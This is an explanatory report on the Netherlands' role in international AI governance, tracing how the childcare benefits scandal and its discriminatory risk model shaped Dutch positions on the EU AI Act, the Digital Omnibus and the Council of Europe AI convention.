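# The Netherlands in international AI governance: the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe convention

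## The childcare benefits scandal and the argument Dutch ministers draw from it

The Dutch case for strict rules on artificial intelligence (AI) draws on the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire). The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly with the help of a computer model that picked out suspect applications. Between 2021 and 2024 the Dutch government took part in three international efforts to set rules for AI. It negotiated the AI Act, an EU regulation that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. It joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a statement by governments on the risks of the most capable AI models. It also had a part in the Framework Convention, a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature in September 2024.

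The AI Act and the Framework Convention went through bodies with nearly the same name. The AI Act went through the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states negotiate and adopt EU laws together with the European Parliament. The Framework Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is based in Strasbourg and is not part of the EU. The scandal also involves the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), which advises on bills and contains the country's highest administrative court.

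Much of the public record of Dutch positions consists of what the cabinet tells parliament. When the European Commission makes a proposal, the cabinet sends parliament an assessment (BNC-fiche). Members can reply with written questions, as the Senate's home affairs committee did in May 2026 after an assessment of the EU's new anti-racism strategy (Vaste commissie voor Binnenlandse Zaken, 2026). They can also pass motions, which ask the government to act but are not legally binding. Ministers have three weeks to answer questions from the lower house, or six if they can justify the delay. The constitution entitles every member to information unless providing it would conflict with the interests of the state.

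In the benefits case, a parliamentary inquiry found that the cabinet had misinformed parliament several times and had refused it information. The finding appears in the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), which the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, wrote at the Dutch lower house's request. Ministers' letters to parliament are therefore good evidence of what a cabinet told parliament, but somewhat weaker evidence of what happened within government.

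### How a small error became a large debt

Dutch parents buy childcare themselves, and under a 2005 law they can claim part of the cost back from the state, depending on their income. They estimate next year's costs, and the tax authority pays them an advance and checks the claim afterwards, sometimes years later. Nearly everyone who applied got an advance.

From 2011 the tax authority had a computer system that could check applications on a much larger scale. The system included a self-learning risk-classification model, which learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and then selected new ones that looked suspect. Citizenship was one of the many indicators it used. According to the Venice Commission, the model selected files for detailed scrutiny but did not decide who had committed fraud or owed money. Selection still mattered a great deal because of the consequences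 scrutiny could have in this case.

The Dutch data protection authority published its findings on the model in July 2020. The tax authority had used applicants' nationality to choose whom to investigate, without any further sign of fraud. This was discriminatory and broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) makes the broader charge that racial profiling was part of the system's design from the outset. The regulator's narrower finding about one criterion is enough to support the argument ministers later made.

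Nationality also seems to have mattered after selection. The government set up the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), an advisory body, in 2022, partly because of the scandal. In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), the commission concludes that nationality, including dual nationality, worked against parents in how intensively officials checked them and reclaimed their benefits.

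Politics made this worse. In 2013 it came out that a criminal ring had brought people to the Netherlands to register as residents, claim housing and healthcare benefits, and go home. The fraud did not involve childcare benefits, but the state secretary for finance announced nine measures against benefit fraud in general, including a stop on advances to applicants with a raised fraud risk. According to the Staatscommissie, the cabinet also began to count any culpable failure to supply information as fraud, although the Council of State had advised it to keep the word for deliberate deceit, so a parent who sent in the wrong form could now be classed as a fraudster.

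In the same year the tax authority set up a team to pursue intermediaries such as childminding agencies. Staff from across the ministries could send it tips, so an investigation could start from a colleague's suspicion, without an algorithm. In its best-known case, CAF 11, the team investigated one childminding centre on the working assumption that 80 per cent of benefit recipients were "bad" and 20 per cent "good". Officials unlawfully stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents but found no fraud. From 2013 on, staff apparently had internal instructions not to help these parents, who could complain only through a call centre.

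The ruinous sums came from Article 26 of the benefits law, under which a person owed "the entire amount of the recovery" after a revision. The tax authority took this to mean that parents who could not prove the hours of care, or had paid only part of their compulsory share of the childcare costs, had to repay the benefit for the whole year. Claims could go back five years. Some families had received about 30,000 euros a year, so five years of claims would leave them owing about 150,000 euros, however small the original mistake.

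The text did not require this reading. In 2009, two years before the computer system was introduced, the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised setting a lower benefit for parents who had not paid their contribution and then looking at each case individually. The tax authority did not follow the advice.

Parents went to court, and some won at first instance. The tax authority appealed, and the judicial division of the Council of State backed it until October 2019. Dutch administrative law forbids decisions that do a citizen disproportionate harm, but the judges held that this rule applies only where a law leaves the authority some discretion, and parliament had deliberately left none. The European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions, but the judges reasoned that an advance is not a possession, since nobody can count on keeping it before the final check. The Dutch constitution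 bars judges from testing acts of parliament against it.

The Venice Commission points out that the same division had been weighing proportionality in other disputes about income-related benefits, so it could have done so in the childcare benefit cases. It did not do so until 23 October 2019, when it ruled that the tax authority could reclaim part of the amount and had to consider the consequences for the family.

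Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence. The label was unjustified in 94 per cent of these cases, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence or had never told the parents the grounds. The prime minister apologised on 15 January 2021, and the cabinet resigned the same day. The Staatscommissie gives no precise figure for putting such cases right, but says that repair and compensation for victims can cost billions of euros.

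### Van Huffelen's argument

On 30 March 2022, fourteen months after the resignation, State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen spoke about the scandal in Brussels, at a conference on AI and the future of Europe (*Toespraak Alexandra van Huffelen*, 2022). She was responsible for digitalisation in the next cabinet. She had previously been responsible for repairing the damage from the benefits scandal, and had met ten of the affected people every week.

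She argued, roughly, that the draft AI Act needed stronger guarantees than the Commission had proposed, because a public body had used a system that helped to violate people's rights and the law in force at the time had not prevented it.

Van Huffelen said that four factors together caused the harm. The risk assessment included discriminatory assumptions. The algorithm turned out to be biased, especially against women and people with an immigration background. No human checked the result. Nobody listened to the people who protested, and even the highest court ruled against them.

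From these lessons she derived four demands:

- Certification of every high-risk AI system before use. (Personally, she added, she would like to see all AI systems certified.)
- Impact assessments that cover fundamental rights over the whole life of a system. The draft Act asked developers to assess certain risks, and privacy law asked the organisations using a system to assess privacy risks. Van Huffelen doubted that this was enough and held up a broader Dutch assessment tool as a model.
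- Clear information for the people affected, and a legal right to complain, in the AI Act or elsewhere.
- A human factor or a human decision wherever a system has a big influence on people.

She also wanted governments to lead by example, with clear prohibitions and duties at every level of administration. This section examines whether the scandal supports these wishes, and the next describes what became of them in the negotiations.

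The data protection authority established that a public system helped to violate rights. One of the four factors fits the record less well. Van Huffelen said that no human verification took place, yet the Venice Commission describes a model that passed files on for detailed scrutiny and a special team that investigated a childminding centre in person. Many people were involved, but the problem was what they believed before they opened the file. Requiring a person to take the final decision does little if that person already assumes that four in five applicants are cheating.

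It is true that existing law did not prevent the harm, but using nationality in this way was already illegal. The GDPR forbade it, and in the Venice Commission's view it also seemed to conflict with a general ban on discrimination by public authorities in a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Netherlands had ratified. Detection and enforcement failed, so a further ban on discrimination would have added little. The speech does have a point that a rule requiring someone to examine a system before it goes live would fill a gap. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticises, among other things, the lack of a human-rights impact assessment.

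Part of the legal gap was also purely Dutch, so closing it did not have to wait for negotiations in Brussels. The country's equal treatment act does not cover one-sided government decisions, such as selecting a citizen for an extra check, except where race is at issue in social security. Outside that exception, people cannot take a complaint to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and have to go to an administrative court at their own cost. According to the Staatscommissie, the minister did not announce work on a bill to close the gap until March 2026.

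The main difficulty with drawing these demands from the scandal is that van Huffelen herself called AI "an amplifier" of the harm and denied that it was "the heart of the problem". If the AI Act had existed in 2011 with everything she asked for, a certifier might well have found citizenship among the indicators and rejected it. The model would then have selected different families, but they would have faced the same Article 26, the same all-or-nothing reading and the same judges. The right to complain comes closest to addressing the central problem, but parents already had a right of appeal. They used it and lost because the highest administrative court accepted the rule they were complaining about.

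The Venice Commission leans towards the same view. It suggests that the law's lack of discretion was arguably the root cause, and that the tax authority then chose to make a harsh law harsher. Its opinion devotes little space to AI and much more to the legislature, the civil service and the courts. The Commission adds that it is in no position to establish causal links, and it relied largely on the Dutch parliament's own inquiry for the facts. Its opinion is therefore a legal judgement about where the safeguards failed and does not measure how much damage each factor caused.

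The Commission's foreign comparisons are perhaps more telling, because neither involves an algorithm. In Norway, the welfare administration misapplied European law for years and wrongly reclaimed benefits from many people, some of whom went to prison for fraud. In Ireland, the state unlawfully charged elderly people in care for nearly three decades. The Commission attributes both cases to rigid rules and weak control.

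Even as an amplifier, the system added to the harm. It let the tax authority run checks on a scale it could not manage before, and a cruel rule does more harm the more people it reaches. The system also determined who those people were. On this reading, AI rules could have made the scandal smaller and less discriminatory without preventing it, which is a decent reason to want such rules but does not show that they would be enough. The Venice Commission also suggested that agencies keep the anonymised data used to train a model so that someone can look for bias later, a practical step missing from the speech. It warned that finding bias in newer self-learning systems could otherwise become next to impossible.

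### What the critics wanted instead

The European Parliament debated the scandal on 5 October 2022, six months after the speech. In the Lithuanian edition of the debate record, *Nyderlandų vaikų priežiūros išmokų skandalas, institucinis rasizmas ir algoritmai* (2022), Dutch members press for more than van Huffelen had asked for.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Green who was negotiating the AI Act for her group, supported much of the cabinet's list, including a human-rights test of how organisations deploy an algorithm, transparency, a strong right to an explanation and compulsory human oversight. But she also wanted to ban algorithms that mark people as criminals or fraudsters on the basis of their personal data. She argued that the algorithm had done what it was supposed to do. In her account, the government had ordered a hard and efficient hunt for fraud, the tax authority had decided that the efficient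 approach was to target people with low incomes or a migration background, and the software carried out that decision.

If this is right, certification has an obvious weakness, because a certifier checks whether a system does its job properly, and in this case the job itself was the problem. Van Sparrentak and van Huffelen both thought the fault lay outside the system, but they disagreed about whether a government should be allowed to use this kind of system at all.

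Others in the chamber criticised the draft Act more directly. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that systems targeting people need very strong safeguards and that the AI Act did not currently provide them. Agnes Jongerius, a Dutch Social Democrat, asked the Commission whether it would support a ban on government algorithms that process dual nationality, perhaps through the AI Act. Samira Rafaela, a Dutch liberal, wanted a moratorium on this profiling and asked what the Commission had done about a clear breach of fundamental rights.

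Equality Commissioner Helena Dalli replied that the case was a matter for Dutch courts and authorities, and that the Commission understood the racial profiling had stopped. Her closing answer did not mention the AI Act.

### Profiling at home since the scandal

Ministers' claim to have learned from the scandal can be tested against what their own government has done since. On 7 May 2026 the Staatscommissie called on the government to stop its current uses of data-driven profiling and to limit any further spread. The term covers selecting and sorting citizens by shared characteristics or behaviour that officials derive from data, for instance to decide whom to check for fraud. *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (NL Times, 2026) describes this as a call for a temporary halt until safeguards are in place. The commission takes a stricter position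 in the report itself: agencies should stop, and if the government insists on continuing, it must first show that there is no direct or indirect discrimination.

The commission proposes replacing profiling with random checks, or checks on everyone. If a model finds more fraud per check than random selection would, giving it up costs the treasury money, but the commission says agencies often cannot demonstrate such an advantage. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, goes further in UvA's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), an interview with the University of Amsterdam. He says research shows that random sampling is at least as effective, which probably doesn't hold for every benefit and every model. Still, it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the agencies, since the people a model wrongly flags are the ones harmed.

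The student finance agency DUO checked students with a migration background more often than others for fraud with grants for living away from home, and in 2024 it apologised for indirect discrimination. Registration of algorithms in the government's public register is often voluntary, and in 2025 the data protection authority complained of slow progress. That year the foundation Algorithm Audit found that public bodies had classed only 13 of 370 government algorithms as high-risk, and it disputed that classification. The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a government that rates its own systems leniently can avoid many of the rules its ministers asked for in Brussels.

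The Staatscommissie also describes a law that lets public bodies link and analyse citizens' data on a large scale. The data protection authority wanted a judge to review such profiling, but the legislature left the review to the agencies themselves.

The political response has been slow. On 10 June 2026, the MP Beckerman (2026) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* to carry out the report's recommendations. A few days later, van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International* that Amnesty had demanded an outright ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government. In July, interior minister Pieter Heerma (2026) told the Senate in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* that the cabinet would respond to the profiling report and the commission's final report together. *Voortgangsbrief discriminatie en racisme oktober 2026* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse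 Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026) suggests that the response was still being planned in mid-October.

*Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) summarises a new case that Dutch media had uncovered earlier that month. According to an internal analysis, the fraud unit of the benefits agency UWV fines people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. The agency's board had held the analysis since December. The social affairs minister wants a thorough investigation. Fines come at the end of a fraud inquiry, well after any selection by a risk model, so even a ban on profiling might leave this kind of unequal treatment in place.

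## What the Netherlands asked for in the AI Act negotiations

### Positions before the talks

Six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Dutch government was mainly worried that the EU would regulate too much. It signed *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, a non-paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states. A non-paper is an informal document in which governments tell the Commission what they would like to see. The other signatories were Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the EU lists the publication date as 8 October 2020.

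*Politico* reported the same day that Denmark had started the initiative and that the signatories had asked the Commission not to over-regulate AI and to leave room for innovation. They wanted the high-risk label to be the exception and preferred voluntary measures, such as labelling schemes, on top of existing law.

The cabinet gave its first formal view of the Commission's proposal on 31 May 2021, in the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Fiche* (2021). It welcomed the proposal and supported strict duties for high-risk systems, those that may seriously affect people's safety or fundamental rights, but it had many practical objections. The Commission's definition of AI covered classical statistics and decision trees as well as machine learning, and the cabinet feared that it would include almost any algorithmic information system. The cabinet also thought compliance would cost more than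 the Commission expected, which was about 10,000 euros for the developer of a high-risk system and 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year for the user. It doubted that 1 to 25 staff per country could supervise the rules.

The cabinet was particularly worried about government agencies, since much of the high-risk list concerned public work such as education, asylum and public services. It could not tell whether an agency that built a system for its own use would count as a "provider", the role with the heaviest duties. For certain government services, it wanted to consider an alternative to the conformity assessment, the check a provider must complete before a system goes into use.

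The caretaker cabinet that wrote the assessment had resigned over the benefits scandal, but the assessment does not mention the scandal. It names discrimination as a risk of AI and treats binding rules as useful, so its tone differs noticeably from that of the non-paper. But by then the government had a concrete proposal to respond to, and it could welcome that proposal, ask for lighter paperwork and still agree with the 14 states' non-paper. The dates don't suggest a sudden change of view either, since the data protection authority published its findings on the tax authority three months before the non-paper.

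The Dutch position shifted more clearly afterwards. In May 2021 the cabinet noted that the proposal gave citizens no new rights, and said it understood that this was not the regulation's purpose. Ten months later, in Brussels, Van Huffelen asked for a right to complain and for certification of every high-risk system.

In between, a new cabinet had taken office and parliament had applied some pressure. In the lower house's written questions on the assessment (Tweede Kamer, *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2021), members of the liberal party D66 remarked that the cabinet had written mostly about economic effects and reminded it of SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a Dutch court had banned. Even the far-right PVV, which feared a new wave of red tape, asked for simple and effective legal protection for people harmed by AI. The scandal probably did change the Dutch position, but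 with a delay and partly through parliament.

### The demands and what became of them

Members of parliament put several of their wishes into motions. The best known is Renske Leijten's, on telling citizens when a public body uses a high-risk algorithm. Others concerned human-rights assessments, discrimination and recommender algorithms, which choose what people see on online platforms. The table compares the main Dutch demands with the Council text (the position member states agreed in December 2022) and the Act adopted in 2024. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system.

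| Dutch demand | Council text, December 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that a high-risk system was used in a decision about them (Leijten motion) | No such duty | Article 26(11): deployers of systems on the high-risk list must inform the people concerned |
| Right to complain | Anyone may complain to the market surveillance authority | Article 85: the same right. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions |
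| Human-rights impact assessment (Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz motion) | No separate assessment, but providers' risk management covers fundamental rights | Article 27: a duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers |
| Anti-discrimination provisions (Van Baarle motion) | Providers examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination | Article 10(2)(f) and (g): providers must also act to detect, prevent and reduce such bias |
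| Ban on social scoring by companies | Yes | Article 5(1)(c): the ban covers public and private bodies |
| Recommender algorithms as high-risk (Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz motion) | No | No entry in Annex III, the high-risk list |
| Exit reports for regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under a regulator's supervision | Yes | Article 57(7): the regulator writes a report. Under Article 57(8) it may become public if both sides agree |

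The Netherlands got six of its seven demands in some form, but that count overstates its success as a negotiator. Three of the six were already in the Council text in much the same form. The duty to inform people and the impact assessment were missing from that text, and the European Parliament added both through its amendments.

In October 2023 the cabinet told the lower house that it had argued for a duty to inform citizens even before the Leijten motion passed, and would keep doing so in the trilogue, the closing talks between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2023). But the Council presidency negotiates for all member states in a trilogue, and the cabinet treated their individual positions as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the Dutch effort added. Parliament's version of the duty also went further than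 the motion, since it covered companies as well as public bodies.

The Act met Van Huffelen's other demands to different degrees. Under Article 43, providers of most systems on the high-risk list check their own compliance, and only some biometric systems need an outside assessment. This falls well short of the certification she wanted. She got more on the human factor. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article reserves the final decision for a human.

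Another motion called for a watermark in AI-generated content that draws on copyrighted work. The cabinet raised this with the Spanish presidency. Article 50(2) now requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, whether or not the model was trained on copyrighted material.

### Where the cabinet wanted less than Parliament

The cabinet did not always support the strictest rules. For example, it disagreed with the European Parliament, which wanted a complete ban on police use of real-time biometric identification in public spaces. Such systems identify people immediately by comparing, for instance, faces on a live camera with a database.

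The Council text also banned it for law enforcement, except where strictly necessary. Police could use it to search for specific victims of crime, to counter a specific and substantial threat to critical infrastructure, life, health or physical safety, or to prevent a terrorist attack. They could also use it to find suspects if the offence was on an EU list and carried a sentence of at least three years, or was another offence carrying at least five. A court or independent authority would normally have to approve each use beforehand.

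The cabinet's view had changed little since 2021, when it called the technology a very serious intrusion on fundamental rights but could imagine a few cases in which the police would need it. As Tweede Kamer records, it supported a ban with exceptions in 2023 and found three parts of the Council's wording too broad:

- A threat to life should have to be "imminent".
- A threat to "health" should not be enough.
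- The clause on five-year offences should go. Countries largely set their own penalties, so a government that made a sexual orientation a crime could otherwise use facial recognition to hunt people down for it.

D66 thought real-time facial recognition went too far in any case. Two years earlier its members had argued that the exceptions largely cancelled out the ban. They pointed out that Dutch police had used facial recognition without a legal basis, simply because they had access to it. Narrower wording does not really answer this objection, which is about what the police do once they have the equipment.

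The cabinet got all three wording changes it asked for. Article 5(1)(h) refers to an imminent threat to life or physical safety and omits health. A closed list of offences, each with a maximum sentence of at least four years, replaces the five-year clause. Parliament's push for a total ban gave the other negotiators a reason to narrow the exceptions, so the Netherlands can hardly claim sole credit for the result.

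The disagreement about predicting crime and fraud is more closely related to the scandal. Parliament wanted to ban systems that use profiling or personal traits to estimate the risk that someone will commit an offence. The cabinet described the proposed ban as covering administrative offences as well as crimes.

The cabinet opposed a full ban, arguing that public bodies can use risk assessments fairly with enough safeguards and that such systems can be of great value to their work. It proposed putting all of them on the high-risk list, which would have made that list much longer than in the Council text. D66 fully supported Parliament's ban and asked the cabinet to argue for it in the negotiations.

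The cabinet's position has some merit, because a full ban might also have caught a model that looks only at relevant facts, such as a claim for more hours of care than a centre is open. But the cabinet gave no evidence for the great value it mentioned, and in 2026 the Staatscommissie found that agencies often cannot show any advantage over random checks. It is also awkward that the government held up the benefits scandal as a warning but opposed the one proposal that might have outlawed the model at the centre of that scandal. Van Sparrentak, who wanted to ban algorithms that mark people as fraudsters, was closer to Parliament's text than to her own government's position.

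Neither side got quite what it wanted. Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that predict crimes solely from a person's profile or personality traits. Annex III classifies other crime-prediction systems used by law enforcement as high-risk. The final ban no longer covers administrative offences, and Annex III has no general entry for systems that predict them.

The Council adopted the Act unanimously on 21 May 2024, so the Netherlands voted in favour.

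### The tax authority's model under the final Act

If the tax authority built the same risk-classification model today and began using it once all the Act's duties applied, it would have to work through several questions whose answers are not entirely certain.

The model would almost certainly count as AI, because it was self-learning and Article 3(1) covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions. A checklist written by officials would probably fall outside the Act, even if it included citizenship, because the recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of the Act) exclude systems that only carry out rules set by people. In 2021 the cabinet complained that the original definition was too broad. The narrower final definition reduces paperwork for some agencies, but it also means that a discriminatory tool can fall outside the Act because it is simple.

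The Act's ban on crime prediction probably would not apply to the model, because it predicted incorrect applications rather than crimes, although the recitals name nationality among the characteristics on which nobody should be judged in this way. A lawyer could also try the ban on social scoring, which forbids, among other things, scoring people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics if this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The treatment of these parents was disproportionate, but the tax authority could reply that the benefits law, rather than the score, caused it.

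The relevant entry in the AI Act's high-risk list is point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The entry on law enforcement is of little use because the recitals exclude systems that tax authorities use for administrative proceedings.

Selecting which files an official will read is probably part of evaluating eligibility, especially when a check so often ended in a demand for repayment. If so, an agency could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks, because Article 6(3) always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. An agency could still argue that its model only selects files and does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. The Dutch proposal to list every system that predicts administrative offences would have removed much of this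 doubt.

If the model is high-risk, the tax authority has the duties of both provider and deployer. It is the provider because it built the model for its own use, which also settles the question the cabinet raised in 2021. It is the deployer because its officials work with the results.

As provider, the tax authority must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the model works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It then carries out its own conformity assessment and registers the system in an EU database. The bias check is the most useful of these duties, since anyone who did it honestly would have found that citizenship was used as an indicator. But the tax authority would be checking its own work, and its own officials had chosen that indicator.

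As deployer, the tax authority would have to assign competent people to oversee the model, tell parents that it is using the model on them, and carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. Under Article 27, the assessment must cover the groups of people affected, the specific harms they may suffer, and what the organisation will do if those harms occur. This is perhaps the only place in the Act where the harshness of the benefits law could have come up, because a serious assessment would have had to mention families repaying a whole year's benefit over a small error. The tax authority would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority but would not need that authority's permission to go ahead.

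Parents would also have gained from a letter telling them that a risk model had been involved, because it would have given them a reason to ask about discrimination years before the data protection authority investigated. They could also have complained to the market surveillance authority, although it cannot cancel a tax debt. The right to an explanation is less certain, because it applies to decisions based on a system's output, and the tax authority could say that an official had made a fresh decision after reading the file.

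The Act would not have covered the parts of the scandal that did not involve the model, such as colleagues' tips and the courts' reading of the benefits law. It also lets each member state decide to what extent regulators can fine public bodies.

The rules for older systems are a further weakness. In June 2023 the cabinet explained, in another *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (Tweede Kamer, 2023), that under the Council text the Act would apply to existing systems only if they were significantly changed. Article 111 of the final Act is stricter for public authorities, which must bring their existing high-risk systems into line by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change them. If the tax authority had still been running a model like this one in 2024, the AI Act would have allowed it to keep using the model unchanged for another six years, though privacy law would not have.

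### The Digital Omnibus

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In the autumn of 2025, while the Commission was preparing to simplify its digital laws, the Netherlands argued against delaying them. Henning (2025), in *Dutch want to clarify AI rules instead of delaying them*, reported on 9 October on a Dutch position paper that also included ideas about reporting duties and privacy rules. In November, the cabinet sent parliament a non-paper on the same subjects. The cabinet wanted the Commission to keep the aims of its digital laws, give organisations practical help with compliance, and make sure regulators across Europe interpreted the rules the same way.

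The Commission presented its Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The duties for systems listed in Annex III would start six months after the Commission decided that enough support, such as technical standards, was available, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest.

A motion by Vermeer, an MP for the farmers' party BBB, called for full support for the Digital Omnibus and a longer postponement of the AI Act. According to PONT Data & Privacy's *Cabinet supports Digital Omnibus, but puts the brakes on postponing AI Act* (2025), the cabinet rejected any further postponement, arguing that it would leave businesses uncertain without reducing their burden and leave citizens less well protected against harm from AI.

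The cabinet was more flexible in its assessment of 12 December, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Fiche* (2025). It now asked for fixed dates and, if there had to be a delay for Annex III systems, a shorter one of perhaps nine months.

The cabinet also objected to a less conspicuous change, the Commission's plan to drop a registration requirement. Under the 2024 Act, a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it appears on the high-risk list. The system is then exempt from the high-risk duties, but the provider must still enter it in a public database. The cabinet replied that dropping this requirement would make supervision harder and save very little work. The requirement was worth defending, given how leniently Dutch public bodies have classified their own algorithms.

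By March 2026 the cabinet had largely got what it wanted on the dates and the register, but not on the length of the delay. State Secretary Willemijn Aerdts told the Senate on 6 March, in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Naderend Raadscompromis Omnibus AI* (2026), that the cabinet still preferred a shorter delay for Annex III systems but had too little support in the Council. She was positive about the overall compromise and called cutting the regulatory burden an important priority.

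The Senate was still examining the proposal and had placed a formal reservation on it. Officials at the Ministerie van Economische Zaken had written in an internal note the day before that they expected the Netherlands would therefore have to abstain in the Council. Aerdts asked the senators to lift the reservation so that the cabinet could express its support.

The Council's negotiating position included the fixed dates and restored the duty to register, as SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) reported later that month. The European Parliament approved the omnibus in June, and the Council gave final approval at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's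 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This was less than a week before the original deadline.

SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that decide on benefits, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products. The rules for benefits systems would have started in May 2027 under the nine-month delay the cabinet had suggested.

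## The Council of Europe convention and who may negotiate it

While the EU was still working on the AI Act, a second set of talks began in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe had set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2021. In June 2022 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, told that committee to draft a binding treaty, which became the Framework Convention. The Dutch cabinet wanted this treaty as well as the AI Act. It expected the treaty to cover some things the Act left out, and countries outside the EU could join it.

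### What the treaty requires

The AI Act places duties directly on the organisations that sell or use AI systems, whereas the Framework Convention places them on its parties, meaning states and the EU, which must then turn them into their own rules. Tractatenblad's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* (2024), the official Dutch publication of the treaty, contains 36 articles, most of them general.

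The treaty covers AI systems throughout their life cycle where they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must protect equality and privacy, provide for transparency and oversight, and make sure someone is accountable for harm. They must also keep identifying and reducing risks for as long as a system exists. They have to assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though they may conclude that none do. An independent body with enough powers, expertise and resources must supervise compliance.

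The treaty covers a system like the tax authority's risk-classification model more clearly than the AI Act does, because it has no high-risk list and applies to any use of AI by a public authority that could interfere with human rights. Article 14 says that people must get enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" a system. That may well include a decision by an official who opened the file because a model had selected it. A checklist written by officials would probably still fall outside the treaty, because Article 2 defines AI in nearly the same words as the Act.

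But the treaty would have given the parents less than this suggests. It requires remedies only as far as a party's other international obligations already do, and only in a way that fits its domestic legal system. Article 14 does not overturn the Dutch judges' view that the European Convention on Human Rights did not protect benefit advances. The cabinet also told parliament in June 2023 that citizens could not rely directly on any of the draft's provisions in court.

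Enforcement is also light. Parties report on their measures within two years, and periodically after that, to a Conference of the Parties made up of their representatives. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty therefore reaches further than the Act but is much easier to comply with.

### The dispute over the mandate

In August 2022 the Commission asked the Council of the EU for permission to negotiate the convention. The draft decision, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Authorisation of the opening of negotiations for a Council of Europe convention* (2022), would have let the Commission negotiate the entire convention on the Union's behalf.

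The Commission argued that the EU had exclusive competence, meaning that only the EU, not its member states, may act or conclude treaties. The EU and its member states normally share power over the internal market. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, however, the EU alone may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or change their scope. The Commission said the convention overlapped heavily with EU law on product safety, services, data protection and equal treatment, and with the AI Act, which was still a proposal.

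In *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, foreign minister Hoekstra (2022) told parliament on 14 October that the Dutch cabinet agreed in part. The cabinet wanted the Commission to negotiate wherever the treaty overlapped with EU law, since conflicting texts would leave member states with contradictory obligations. It accepted that most of the subject matter seemed to fall under exclusive EU competence. For the remaining parts, possibly including human rights, democracy, law enforcement and national security, it wanted member states, including the Netherlands, to negotiate for themselves. It also wanted the outcome to be a mixed treaty, to which both the EU and its member states become parties.

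One of the cabinet's three reasons was that the draft treaty covered matters the Act did not. The Act concentrates on those who put products on the market, whereas the treaty dealt more with how organisations use AI to make decisions about people, and with the public sector in general. The cabinet saw a risk that, if the Commission negotiated everything, nobody could raise a subject missing from the Act.

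The cabinet also thought that countries outside the EU would have little reason to take part if the talks could only repeat what the EU had decided, since EU members form a majority of the Council of Europe's 46 states. It hoped for a convention like the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, which aimed to set a worldwide standard, and noted that the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel join such talks on an equal footing.

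Finally, the EU had not yet agreed its own rules. The cabinet asked how the Commission could use its mandate while member states still disagreed on basic points such as the definition of AI. The Commission had once negotiated a revision of the Council of Europe's data protection convention while the EU was writing the GDPR, but the EU already had privacy rules then.

The argument about missing subjects is probably the most important one for people in the position of the benefits parents. Hoekstra's assessment refers to draft provisions that would give citizens more ways to exercise their rights, though it does not mention the scandal. It says that under a full Commission mandate the Netherlands could no longer look for allies on these points, which is a good reason to want a seat. The assessment also argues that states are better placed to arrange the relationship between government and citizen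 in administrative law, because such law has a national history. This is less convincing coming from the Netherlands, where national administrative law had just failed tens of thousands of parents.

In 2022, the unfinished state of the EU's rules was a reason to go slowly or to give the Commission a narrow mandate, but that argument would no longer apply once the AI Act became law.

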